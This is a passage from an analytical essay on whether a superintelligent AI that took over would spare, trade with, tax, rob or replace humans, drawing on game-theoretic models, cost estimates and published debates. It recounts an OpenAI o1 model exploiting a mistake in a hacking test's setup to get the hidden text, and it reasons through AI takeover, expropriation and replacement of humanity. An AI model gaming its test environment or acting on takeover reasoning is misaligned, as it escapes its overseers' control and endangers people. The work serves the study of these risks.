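AIs might also change the law. *Superintelligence and Law* expects that they may come to write and enforce it. They could then tax land so heavily that only AIs could afford to keep any. The tax would formally apply to humans and AIs alike, but an AI might not mind paying it much if it got a thousand times more out of an acre than a person could.

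Hanson's argument works best if AIs come to depend on laws that already protect people, and if rewriting those laws would be risky for the AIs. This is more likely if AIs join human institutions gradually than if they set up their own, which is one reason Assadi wants to give AIs property rights. Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal.

### Robbery as a warning to other AIs

According to the reputation argument, if AIs robbed people, each AI would wonder whether it might be robbed next. This argument doesn't depend on any particular law.

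Assadi asks why the other American states don't seize the wealth of Alaska, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and took peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921, and had to retreat within a few years as the economy collapsed. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation wasn't the only cause of the collapse.

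Suppose ten AIs own 100 units of wealth each, and people own 50 in total. If the AIs seize people's wealth and divide it equally, each gains 5 units. But if the seizure also makes each AI 6 percentage points more likely to lose its own 100 units later, each loses 6 units on average, so they do better to leave people alone. If people owned only 1 unit, each AI would gain a tenth of a unit, and an extra risk of just over a tenth of a percentage point would deter it. People therefore become less tempting to rob as their share of the wealth shrinks, as long as robbing them still makes AIs feel less safe.

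The fear disappears if every AI is sure that only humans will be robbed. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can settle on a different rule, such as property rights only for AIs, or only for agents with superhuman skill at coordinating.

Hanson doubts that stopping would be so easy. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argues that fear of a slippery slope makes the first round of robbery much harder. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are also harder to rob, because they hear about the plan early, retaliate, and suggest robbing someone else. He sees no more reason for well-integrated robots to exterminate people than for us to exterminate retirees.

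But young people expect to retire one day, and most of them love their parents. An indifferent AI wouldn't love people or expect to become one. It might, however, expect newer AIs to overtake it. If it thought that "only AIs have property" would soon become "only the latest AIs have property", it would have a selfish reason to defend people's property rights. This is the most plausible form of the argument, because the AI would share people's risk of losing what they own.

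A group can deal honestly with its own members while robbing outsiders. European settlers in North America, for example, generally respected each other's land titles while they took land from Native Americans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Europeans broke treaties once the tribes could no longer resist, although some factions mostly kept their word.

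Assadi replies that conquerors usually didn't take everything, and that some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands until 1948. He also argues that the United States harmed itself by expelling the Cherokees, because other tribes then found it harder to take its offers seriously, which made later wars worse. But this example also supports the critics, because a robbery mainly frightens those who think they resemble the victim. The other tribes grew wary, while settlers went on trusting each other's property rights.

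Assadi concedes that taking everything may have benefited the colonists in Tasmania, who killed much of the native population in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly confronted them, and safer if many kinds of AI had grown up inside mixed organisations. He points out that Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though it is far better at coordinating than he is. But Amazon answers to a government that would punish it, and a society of superintelligences might have no similar authority over it.

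### Arbiters, allies and holders of pledges

People might also be useful to AIs that don't trust each other. Two AIs in a dispute could ask people to decide it, since people would be independent of both and too weak to use the role to seize power.

People could also hold pledges. Suppose two AIs make an agreement, and either could gain 6 units by breaking it. Each gives people control of something worth 10 units, such as a data centre, which they will hand to the other AI if its owner cheats. Cheating would then lose 4 units overall. But if the cheat has a 50% chance of getting its pledge back by force or deception, it loses only 5 units on average and still gains 6. The pledge deters cheating only if that chance is below 40%, and holding the pledge gives a would-be cheat a reason to attack the people who have it.

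People would matter most as allies in a close contest between AIs. If two AIs each had 48% of the world's power and people had 4%, people could decide which AI won. If one AI had 60%, it could ignore them. Even in a close contest, each AI might prefer to remove people before the other recruited them.

The main objection is that AIs can ignore a weak arbiter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board marked with options. They predict that the humans in the city would soon hold nearly all the real power, regardless of the law.

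Weak arbiters sometimes work. Courts don't command armies, but governments often obey them because defying them would provoke other powerful people. Similarly, AIs might obey a human arbiter if they expected the other AIs to punish any that didn't. But the AIs would then be the enforcers, and they could choose a different arbiter.

Two AIs that need a go-between might build one instead of relying on humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two could jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust. Assadi calls such a system a "treaty bot" and warns that one side might hide a back door in it, or that the less sophisticated side might be unable to inspect it. Human arbiters have the advantage that neither AI designed them, but either AI might be able to deceive or bribe them. People would therefore be useful go-betweens only while AIs couldn't build a more trustworthy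 one, and only if people were hard to manipulate and the AIs had reason to respect their decisions.

### AIs that can read each other's code

AIs might not need law, reputation or arbiters if they could inspect each other's minds. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to inform on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares use these sentences:

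| | B stays silent | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 2 years each | A gets 4 years, B gets 1 |
| A informs | A gets 1 year, B gets 4 | 3 years each |

Whatever B does, A gets a year less by informing, and the same is true for B. If each cares only about his own sentence, both inform and get 3 years, although both would have preferred 2.

Now suppose each prisoner submits a computer program to decide for him, and each program can read the other's code. Both could submit a program that stays silent if the other program is identical and informs otherwise. Each prisoner then gets 2 years. If one prisoner switches to a program that always informs, the programs no longer match, so both inform and he gets 3 years. Neither can do better by changing only his own program, so this is a program equilibrium.

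Requiring identical code is fragile, because a single different character would end cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which their institute, MIRI, analysed in a 2014 paper. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although the arrangement seems circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If that were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots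 cooperate.

People couldn't join such an agreement, because they can't read an AI's mind well enough to verify what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to someone considering a used car priced at $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to her if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so she should buy it only if the chance that it works is above 80%. A dealer who can tell that she knows nothing about cars has an incentive to sell her a broken one, even if he is honest with mechanics.

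Inspection would also weaken the reputation argument. If an AI could verify that another AI robs humans but never AIs, it would learn nothing new from watching that AI rob humans.

But FairBot is a short program, and Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Sharing their networks might help AIs trust each other without making their promises perfectly credible. Superintelligences might redesign themselves to be easier to check, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Until they did, they would have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, including how they had treated people.

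### How current models treat human and AI writing

Experiments with language models offer some early evidence about whether AIs favour other AIs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer things that an AI has described. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had language models write their own version of each. Other models, or sometimes the same one, then chose between the two versions without being told who had written which, for example by recommending one product to buy.

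The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models. Some strongly tended to choose whichever text came first, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders. They also asked 13 human research assistants to choose, in case the AI's descriptions were simply better. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's version.

| Item | AI writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
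|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The models favored the AI's version more than people did in every case but the last. Laurito and colleagues suggest that AI-written prose may make models judge whatever it describes more favorably. They worry that people may have to pay for AI writing help to avoid discrimination, and that an economy of AI agents might gradually exclude people.

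This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The models are old, and only six people judged each kind of item. The models were reacting to style, so a person who used an AI to write her advertisement would have benefited from the same bias. Choosing between advertisements also differs from deciding whether to keep a promise or rob someone.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025, revised June 2026) tested whether models favour résumés they have written themselves. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred their own résumés to human ones even when content quality was similar, with a bias of 68% to 88%. They also preferred their own résumés to those written by other models. If future AIs favoured themselves over other AIs as well as over people, they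 would have less reason to trust a rule that protected only AIs. That would support the reputation argument, though a bias in judging résumés is weak evidence of how AIs would treat property.

### Rewards from distant civilisations or simulators

An AI might also spare people because someone far away would reward it for doing so. People wouldn't have to supply anything themselves. They would be like a rare species that a foreign charity pays a landowner to leave alone.

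David Matolcsi (2024) sets out a detailed version in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He imagines that a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its values, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over its world.

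If a simulated AI takes over and spares its humans, the civilisation running the simulation gives it ten real planets. To qualify, the AI must change its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, it will get at most a server to run on.

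A real AI that has just taken over can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability that it is. If it spares people, it gains ten planets with probability s and gives up one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − s. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10s > 1 − s,

which means that s has to be above 1/11, or about 9%.

An AI would give up little by sparing the Earth in such a trade. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the sun's light. He argues that an AI still wouldn't give this up for nothing, but Matolcsi proposes offering the AI something in return.

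If keeping the Earth habitable slowed the AI's expansion into space, the AI could lose much more than the planet, because some galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a one-year delay would lose one part in five billion of the reachable universe. He thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million if aliens were expanding towards us.

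Whether anyone would have enough to compensate the AIs depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. If one succeeded for every thousand that failed, it would have to compensate a thousand AIs. Giving each AI one 100-millionth of everything it owned would take about a hundred-thousandth of the total. If only one in a billion succeeded, it would owe ten times everything it owned.

Soares thinks success could be far rarer than that. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If success required 75 quantum coin-flips to go humanity's way, it would happen in only one branch in about 4 × 10²². The survivors could then trade away all their matter and still struggle to get one star for the branches that failed. Matolcsi replies that the survivors could come from a branch that split from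 ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled. Soares answers that survivors in more distant branches would have many more failed civilisations to rescue, and less reason to choose ours.

One commenter objects that an AI could run simulations too. After wiping out its own humans, it could simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored people. Matolcsi thinks people would offer larger rewards, because some of them would give up many planets to save the Earth, while an AI that only wanted as much matter as possible wouldn't give up more than one planet to gain one.

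Others doubt that the successful civilisation would keep its promise. Once its members were safe, they might prefer to keep the planets for themselves, and nothing we say today can bind them. One commenter compares this to a child who vows to spend all his future money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well honour a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. The AI also wouldn't need to be certain of its reward, since doubling the amount promised would make up for a 50% chance of receiving nothing.

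Even if the argument persuaded the AI, it might not protect people during a takeover. Matolcsi would give the AI a smaller reward the more people it killed, but he accepts that an AI in a hurry might still use weapons of mass destruction. Losing a few planets would matter little to it compared with a better chance of controlling the universe.

After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his claim that distant payers couldn't direct their rewards to the right AIs. He also accepted that some aliens might pay to keep a mutual agreement. But he still thinks the simulations are unnecessary, because aliens who met the AI could buy the people from it. The AI would then only have to keep a record of people's brains to sell, and the buyers might have their own plans for those people.

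## What keeping humans would cost

The uses for humans described so far are mostly small, uncertain or temporary, so whether a superintelligence would have reason to keep humans depends a lot on the three parts of friction: the resources people use, the supervision they need and the risk they pose.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

People who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone often point out that the solar system is enormous and the Earth is a tiny part of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky works out how tiny. He supposes that the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. To spare the Earth, the AI would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that now falls on it. The Earth has a radius r of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance d of about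 150 billion metres, so it catches

πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77.

Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could do it fewer than three billion times, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. An AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would likewise have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted. Yudkowsky argues that it would need a reason to give up even that little energy, and that the size of the solar system isn't one.

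But if people's work or knowledge were worth more to the AI than half a billionth of the Sun's output, plus whatever else they needed, sunlight would be no obstacle to keeping them. The AI could also keep people alive with much less than all of Earth's sunlight, because most of it falls on oceans, deserts and forests. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need only 800 gigawatts. On the scale where Earth's sunlight is $77 of Arnault's fortune, that is about a thirtieth of a cent, though growing their food would take many times more.

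### Too dark or too hot

A Dyson sphere could also heat the Earth. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculates what would happen if someone built one out of solar panels. He told pv magazine that a project on this scale is "absurd and comical", at least today.

A sphere of solar panels inside the Earth's orbit would block the planet's sunlight unless the builders kept a gap that moved with the Earth. A sphere outside the orbit would let the sunlight through, but its panels would absorb the light that missed the Earth and radiate some of it back as heat. A complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

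Peters suggests a partial sphere instead, at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of the sky around the Sun, collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon.

If an AI stopped at 22% for the Earth's sake, it would give up far more than $77. But it wouldn't have to stop there. Peters mentions that the Earth would need a temperature control system, which a superintelligence could presumably make powerful enough. A sunshade wouldn't be enough, because the heat would come from every direction, but the Earth is so small compared with the sphere that protecting it would probably still take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. The AI could also move people into shelters and let the Earth overheat.

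### The cost of waiting

An AI's factories could make the Earth too hot for people long before the AI built anything around the Sun. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts of power, and the Earth receives nearly 10,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use doubled every year, which is roughly the rate Binder thinks possible for output, it would match the sunlight after about 13 years. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would raise the Earth's temperature by tens of degrees. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would have to slow its growth or move its industry into space sooner than it wanted to.

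Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Protecting the whole Earth would take the most resources. Keeping people in shelters would take fewer, and running digital copies of their brains might use only a trillionth. These are guesses, but they fit with Ord's estimate for a one-year delay, which implies that the AI would lose about one part in 60 billion of its eventual resources from a one-month delay.

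Small reasons to keep people may not be enough if the AI is impatient. If it values everything 1% less for each month it has to wait, a month's delay would lose it 1% of its future's value, ten million times the billionth above. Redwood Research adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to make a deal with people instead.

Competition between AIs could also make waiting risky. If two AIs each double their industry every year and one pauses for a month, the one that pauses ends up about 6% behind. The pause would barely reduce their combined resources in the long run, but it could make the slower one lose a war. They could agree to pause together if they trusted each other enough.

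An AI might have a small reason to keep people alive and never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing very minor goals unrelated to their main work, because even a small project needs someone to organise it. Redwood Research thinks a superintelligence would probably be better at this. Redwood puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, while a commenter on its post gave no more than 10–15%. Both figures include AIs that care slightly about people for people's own sake. An indifferent AI would need a different reason, such as an offer of something in return from someone who did care.

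### Keeping watch

An AI could avoid the delays and errors of working with people by not giving them any work, but it would still have to monitor them if they might cause trouble. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt to build another superintelligence, especially since people would try to evade the monitoring.

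A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every person using a tiny part of its resources. Suppose each person had ten AI guards, each using 1,000 watts. The guards would need 80 terawatts, which is more than four times what humanity uses today but equivalent to only about 3.5 cents on Arnault's scale.

So the energy for guards wouldn't be a serious objection to keeping people. It is harder to know whether the guards would succeed, because they might have to keep succeeding for millions of years. Someone might eventually work out in her head how to build an AI, and find a computer the guards had overlooked. But the AI would have to secure its equipment against other threats anyway, and it could use much of that protection against people too.

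### A second superintelligence

Soares sees less danger to a superintelligence from people themselves than from a second superintelligence they might build. If the first one left people alone, it would have to make everything it built strong enough to withstand an opponent whose abilities it couldn't predict.

The following illustration uses made-up numbers to show how small the risk could be and still matter. Suppose the AI's future consists of all the Sun's energy, and that a rival built by humans would cost it half of that. If p is the chance that people build such a rival, leaving them alone costs the AI p/2 on average. This equals the cost of the Earth's sunlight when

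p/2 = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in a billion. If p were one in a million, the risk would cost about 1,100 times as much as the sunlight, or $85,000 of Arnault's money.

This p is the total chance over the whole time that people are around. If they survived for a billion years, a p of one in a billion would mean an average chance of about one in 10¹⁸ each year. But a rival built in the distant future would be less dangerous than one built next year, because once the AI had spread to thousands of other stars, a newcomer on Earth would be unlikely to take half of what it owned.

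### The danger of attacking

Attacking people also carries risks. Suppose an attack has a one in a million chance of going so badly that the AI loses half its future, while leaving people alone has a one in a billion chance of the same loss. Attacking is then a thousand times riskier than leaving them alone, and that risk also outweighs the gain from taking the Earth's sunlight. This argument fails if people are likely enough to build a rival. If they had a 1% chance of doing so, the AI would have good reason to accept a one in a million chance of disaster.

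If the AI attacked early, it would also lose the human workers it still needed to run its mines and power stations. Redwood Research suggests that sparing people could help the AI keep human allies for a while. The agreements the two sides could make would partly determine whether either felt safer striking first.

The AI might also be able to remove most of the risk without killing anyone. People can't train another superintelligence without large numbers of chips, so the AI could take the chips and guard the factories that make them. This would make people much poorer, and they would probably resist.

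### A secure AI has less to fear

The risk from people should shrink as the AI becomes more powerful. According to a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. If so, the AI would lose less to this risk than it would by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The commenter still thinks that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict.

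Redwood Research likewise expects more deaths if the AI is only just strong enough to take over, since it might kill people to protect a weak hold on power. People would therefore be in most danger while the AI could remove them but couldn't yet safely ignore them.

Matthew Barnett, who generally wants AI development to go faster, made a related argument in 2024. If people were slow, weak and unintelligent compared with AIs, AIs could easily kill them but would have almost no reason to. Barnett compares such killing to Jeff Bezos stealing from a minimum-wage worker because she threatens his power. AIs could become far richer than people by selling their labour honestly, without the expense and danger of overthrowing anyone.

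Barnett's argument is a good reply to the fear that people themselves would threaten the AI, but a weaker reply to Soares's worry about what people might build. Barnett imagines a world with many competing AIs, where one more would make little difference, and he makes an exception for a single AI vastly more powerful than everyone else combined. For that AI, a new superintelligence could be the only serious threat left.

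His argument also doesn't cover the resources people use. Bezos wouldn't gain much by robbing the worker, but he might well want to buy the land under her house. One reader objected that AIs could get more value from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour. Barnett, like Assadi, relies on property rights to prevent this.

### Goals that can be satisfied

The resources humans use would not matter to an AI that already had enough for its goals. A goal is satiable if, past some point, more resources don't help achieve it, and insatiable if more resources always help at least a little. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem might need only a few power stations, while one that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could always use more matter and energy.

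Some goals fall in between. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares discusses an AI that mainly wants to protect its own reward signal. Its first star would help greatly with this, but its last would add very little, so it might give up the last one for a small reward. He argues that somebody would still have to offer it something it wanted.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect insatiable goals. One is that companies wouldn't be content with an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Another is that even an easygoing AI might build an ambitious one to do its work, because that could be the easiest way to reach its target.

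He also expects an AI's goals to have many parts, and a single insatiable part would be enough to make the AI want all the sunlight. If it had 100 separate goals, each with a 95% chance of being satiable, the chance that all of them were satiable would be only 0.6%. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about human goals, which are varied but not satiable. If people could fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations, they wouldn't set a galaxy aside for an alien that loved titanium cubes.

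Yudkowsky's evidence from existing AI is less convincing. He describes a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve hidden text from another program. The program had failed to start, so o1 used a mistake in the test's setup to start a new copy that printed the text. This shows that training on hard problems can make a model very persistent. But o1's goal was satiable, since it had nothing left to do once it had the text. A superintelligence could be just as persistent and still stop when it had finished.

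Even an AI with limited wants might still be dangerous to live beside. It might not want the Earth's sunlight, but it would still want to protect what it had. If its other wants were already met, it might use its spare resources to reduce even a one in a billion chance of losing what it had to a rival.

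## When taking pays less than trading

Even if what people produce is worth more to a superintelligence than the trouble of dealing with them, the AI still has to decide whether to pay for it or take it. Thompson models this decision as four small games between people and an AI that wants their zinc. In the first game people can punish theft, and their position gets worse in each game after that. He ranks the payoffs without giving figures, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

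### When people can punish theft

The AI moves first and either trades or steals. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Punishing the AI gets the zinc back but costs people C, while letting the theft go costs them H. The AI gets S if it steals and escapes punishment, E if it trades, and −P if people punish it, with

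S > E > −P.

Once the AI has stolen, people punish it only if C is smaller than H. The AI anticipates this, so it trades if C is smaller than H and steals otherwise.

The threat of punishment won't stop an AI from stealing if people would lose more by punishing it than they lose from the theft. For example, suppose the AI gains 10 units by stealing or 5 by trading, and loses 7 if it is punished. If people lose 8 from the theft and would lose 6 by punishing it, they have reason to punish, so the AI trades. If they would lose 9 by punishing it, they don't, so the AI steals.

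An AI could therefore get away with many thefts that are too small to be worth punishing. Thompson accepts this and compares it to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. This game has only one round, so it doesn't account for the fact that people might punish even a small theft to discourage the next one.

### When people can leave

In the next game, the AI has equally strong rivals nearby. Each AI can take what it likes in its own territory but nothing in anyone else's. The game now repeats forever, and in each period the AI can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking only part of what people have. People can then do nothing, try to punish the AI, or flee by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI is now too strong for punishment to work, so people never try it.

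Let S be the AI's payoff from stealing everything, T its payoff from skimming, s what it gets in each period after people have fled, and E its payoff from trade. Thompson ranks them

S > T > s > E.

In this model, people would rather trade with the AI than have it skim from them, but they would accept skimming rather than flee. They would flee rather than stay with an AI that steals everything. They also follow a "grim trigger" strategy, so if the AI ever steals everything, they flee and never come back.

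The AI has to compare a large gain now with smaller gains that continue. Its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period's payoff. Skimming forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing everything gets it S once and s in every later period. It therefore skims if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

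δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, this becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 60 in total and stealing everything is worth 28. If δ is 0.3, skimming is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9, so the AI takes everything and lets people go.

The AI never trades, however patient it is, because skimming gets it more than trading in every period. People's only protection is that they can move to a thief who takes less, which Thompson calls a "market for theft". He suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent.

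This protection fails if the AIs collude. It also depends on the AI losing something when people leave. People can take their skills and perhaps some machinery with them, but not their mines, farmland or sunlight. An AI that mainly wanted those would prefer that people leave.

### When there is nowhere to go

People might be unable to leave because the AIs collude, or because one AI is far stronger than all the others. In this game, people have no moves, and the AI chooses whether to trade with them, steal everything, or tax them. The tax funds no services, but it leaves people enough zinc that they still have a reason to produce more.

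The payoffs have the same order as before, S > T > s > E, but T is now the payoff from taxing. After a theft, the AI's income falls to s because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce, and perhaps fewer tools. The condition for taxing is still δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, which gives δ ≥ 0.5 with the same numbers. The AI taxes if it is patient enough to meet this condition and steals otherwise, so it doesn't trade in either case.

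Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up, so most of its existence lies in the future. Some researchers have proposed training AI to care only about the short term, to make it less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in next year would have no reason to leave people anything. He adds that a patient AI might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate, as some rulers have done, if that led people to produce enough extra zinc.

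But even an immortal AI might act impatiently while its industry was growing fast. If it could double its industry every year, which Binder thinks is possible for a while, a tonne of zinc today would be worth as much to it as two tonnes next year. Its δ would then be 0.5, right at the threshold in the example, even if it cared equally about every year. This period of fast growth is also when people would be getting used to the AI's rule.

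Thompson accepts that slavery fits this game, with the AI as a rational slave-owner instead of a rational autocrat. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output enough, and wouldn't torture people if it made them produce less. He thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. It wouldn't protect them from cruelty that made them work harder, and it wouldn't help people too old or ill to work unless neglecting them made the others less productive.

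### Payment in advance

In the last game, the AI has only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AIs have weak control over the same territory. Thompson argues that the AI might pay for the zinc instead of taking it all, even though it has no future income from these people to protect. The argument uses a model that Peter Leeson developed to explain trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

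People move first. They can produce a large stock of zinc for trade, or only enough for themselves. The AI then steals, trades or ignores them. Its payoffs are S from stealing a large stock, E from trading, I from ignoring people, and s from stealing the little they have when they produce only for themselves:

S > E > I > s.

If people produce a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. They expect this, so they produce only enough for themselves. Stealing that small amount then gets the AI less than ignoring them, because it has better uses for its energy and attention. But it can still get more zinc by paying people before they produce it. They deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI will take what little they have.

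The AI has to wait for its zinc, so trading is worth only βE to it, where β is its discount factor for the wait. It pays in advance if βE is at least I, or

β ≥ I/E.

With I = 4 and E = 5, the AI pays only if β is at least 0.8. If β is 0.9, the trade is worth 4.5, so the AI pays. If β is 0.7, the trade is worth only 3.5, so the AI ignores people and they stay poor.

The AI therefore trades here, even though it is all-powerful and will never deal with people again, mainly because trade is now its second-best option. In the games with skimming and taxing, trade was the worst. When Thompson's AI rules people who have nowhere to go, stealing from them brings in more than buying from them, even after they have lost their reason to work. But if they can cut production to bare subsistence, there is hardly anything left to steal.

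This threat would be hard to carry out. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but billions of people would have to stop producing a surplus together, and anyone who kept producing one would give the AI something to steal. The threat also works only if the AI can't force people to work. Thompson allows for slavery when there is a single dominant AI, but in this game the AI can take zinc and can't make anyone mine it.

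The payment also has to be something the AI can't take back. It can't take back food that people have eaten, but it could switch off computing power it had lent them. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI has no chance to take the payment back.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could bribe it to pollute less, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to do so. But they would need to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't take, and an AI that needs nothing from people may not want anything they have.

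### Adding the option to replace people

In all four games, the AI can trade with people or rob them, and in the last one it can also ignore them. It can never remove them and use their land and energy for something better. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) had already objected in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that the argument from trade leaves out this option. They note that people eliminate species of low economic value to make room for more people, for example by clearing a forest to build homes.

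Replacement is easy to add to the game with a single dominant AI, although Thompson doesn't do so. Let R be what the AI gets in each period once machines have taken people's place, and C the one-time cost of removing people and building the machines. C includes lost production and the risk that the attempt goes wrong. Replacing people is worth R/(1 − δ) − C, and taxing them is worth T/(1 − δ), so replacing them wins if

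(R − T)/(1 − δ) > C.

Suppose R = 7, T = 6 and C = 20. Machines would bring in only one more unit per period than people do. If δ is 0.9, an extra unit in every period is worth 10 in total, which doesn't cover the cost. If δ is 0.95, it is worth exactly 20, and above 0.95 the AI replaces people.

| δ | Steal everything | Tax forever | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | 10 | −8.3 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 50 |
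| 0.98 | 108 | 300 | 330 |

When the AI's only alternative to taxing people was stealing everything, people were safer if it was patient. Once it can also replace them, more patience can put them at risk, because replacing people is an investment and patient agents are more willing to invest. In this example, people are safest with an AI that is patient enough to tax them but not patient enough to replace them. If a period is a year, an AI with a δ of 0.95 wants a return of about 5% a year, and many human investors accept less. Thompson's immortal AI might easily be even more patient than those investors.

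An AI that planned to replace people would also have no reason to leave them anything in the meantime. If it stole everything in the last period before replacing them, it would get 10 units in that period instead of 6. This lowers the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.94. The difference is small, but it means a tax that had long been stable could end in complete confiscation.

The result depends heavily on R and C. If machines brought in only 6.1 units per period, δ would have to be above 0.995. If they brought in less than 6, the AI would not replace people, however patient it was. If instead C fell from 20 to 5, a δ above 0.8 would be enough. Better robots would tend to raise R and lower C.

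The AI might wait for C to fall. Suppose δ is 0.98 and the AI expects C to drop from 20 to 10 in the next period. Replacing people now is worth 330 to the AI, while taxing them for one more period and then replacing them is worth about 339. People might therefore live for years under an AI that taxed them moderately and be unable to tell from its behaviour whether it meant to keep them.

C could be high. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, which we have an incentive to look after because their pollination would not be trivial to replace. Substitutes for people could also be dangerous to the AI. Thompson cites a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip-making AI might not seize everything because it couldn't control the other AIs it sent to do it. An AI that built machines clever enough to do all of people's work might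 have the same problem. Thompson sets this aside by assuming that his superintelligence can control its subordinates. That assumption makes his AI harder for people to resist, but it also makes people easier to replace.

An AI's option to replace people weakens the other protections too. People can't escape to a rival AI if it would rather have their land without them. Paying people in advance has to be worth more to the AI than replacing them, as well as more than ignoring them. In the earlier example, if replacing them would be worth 5 or more to the AI, it won't pay, however patient it is. Punishment is weakened least, because people who can punish theft may also be able to punish an attempt to remove them, though they would have to do it before the attempt succeeded.

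### Older models of power and exchange

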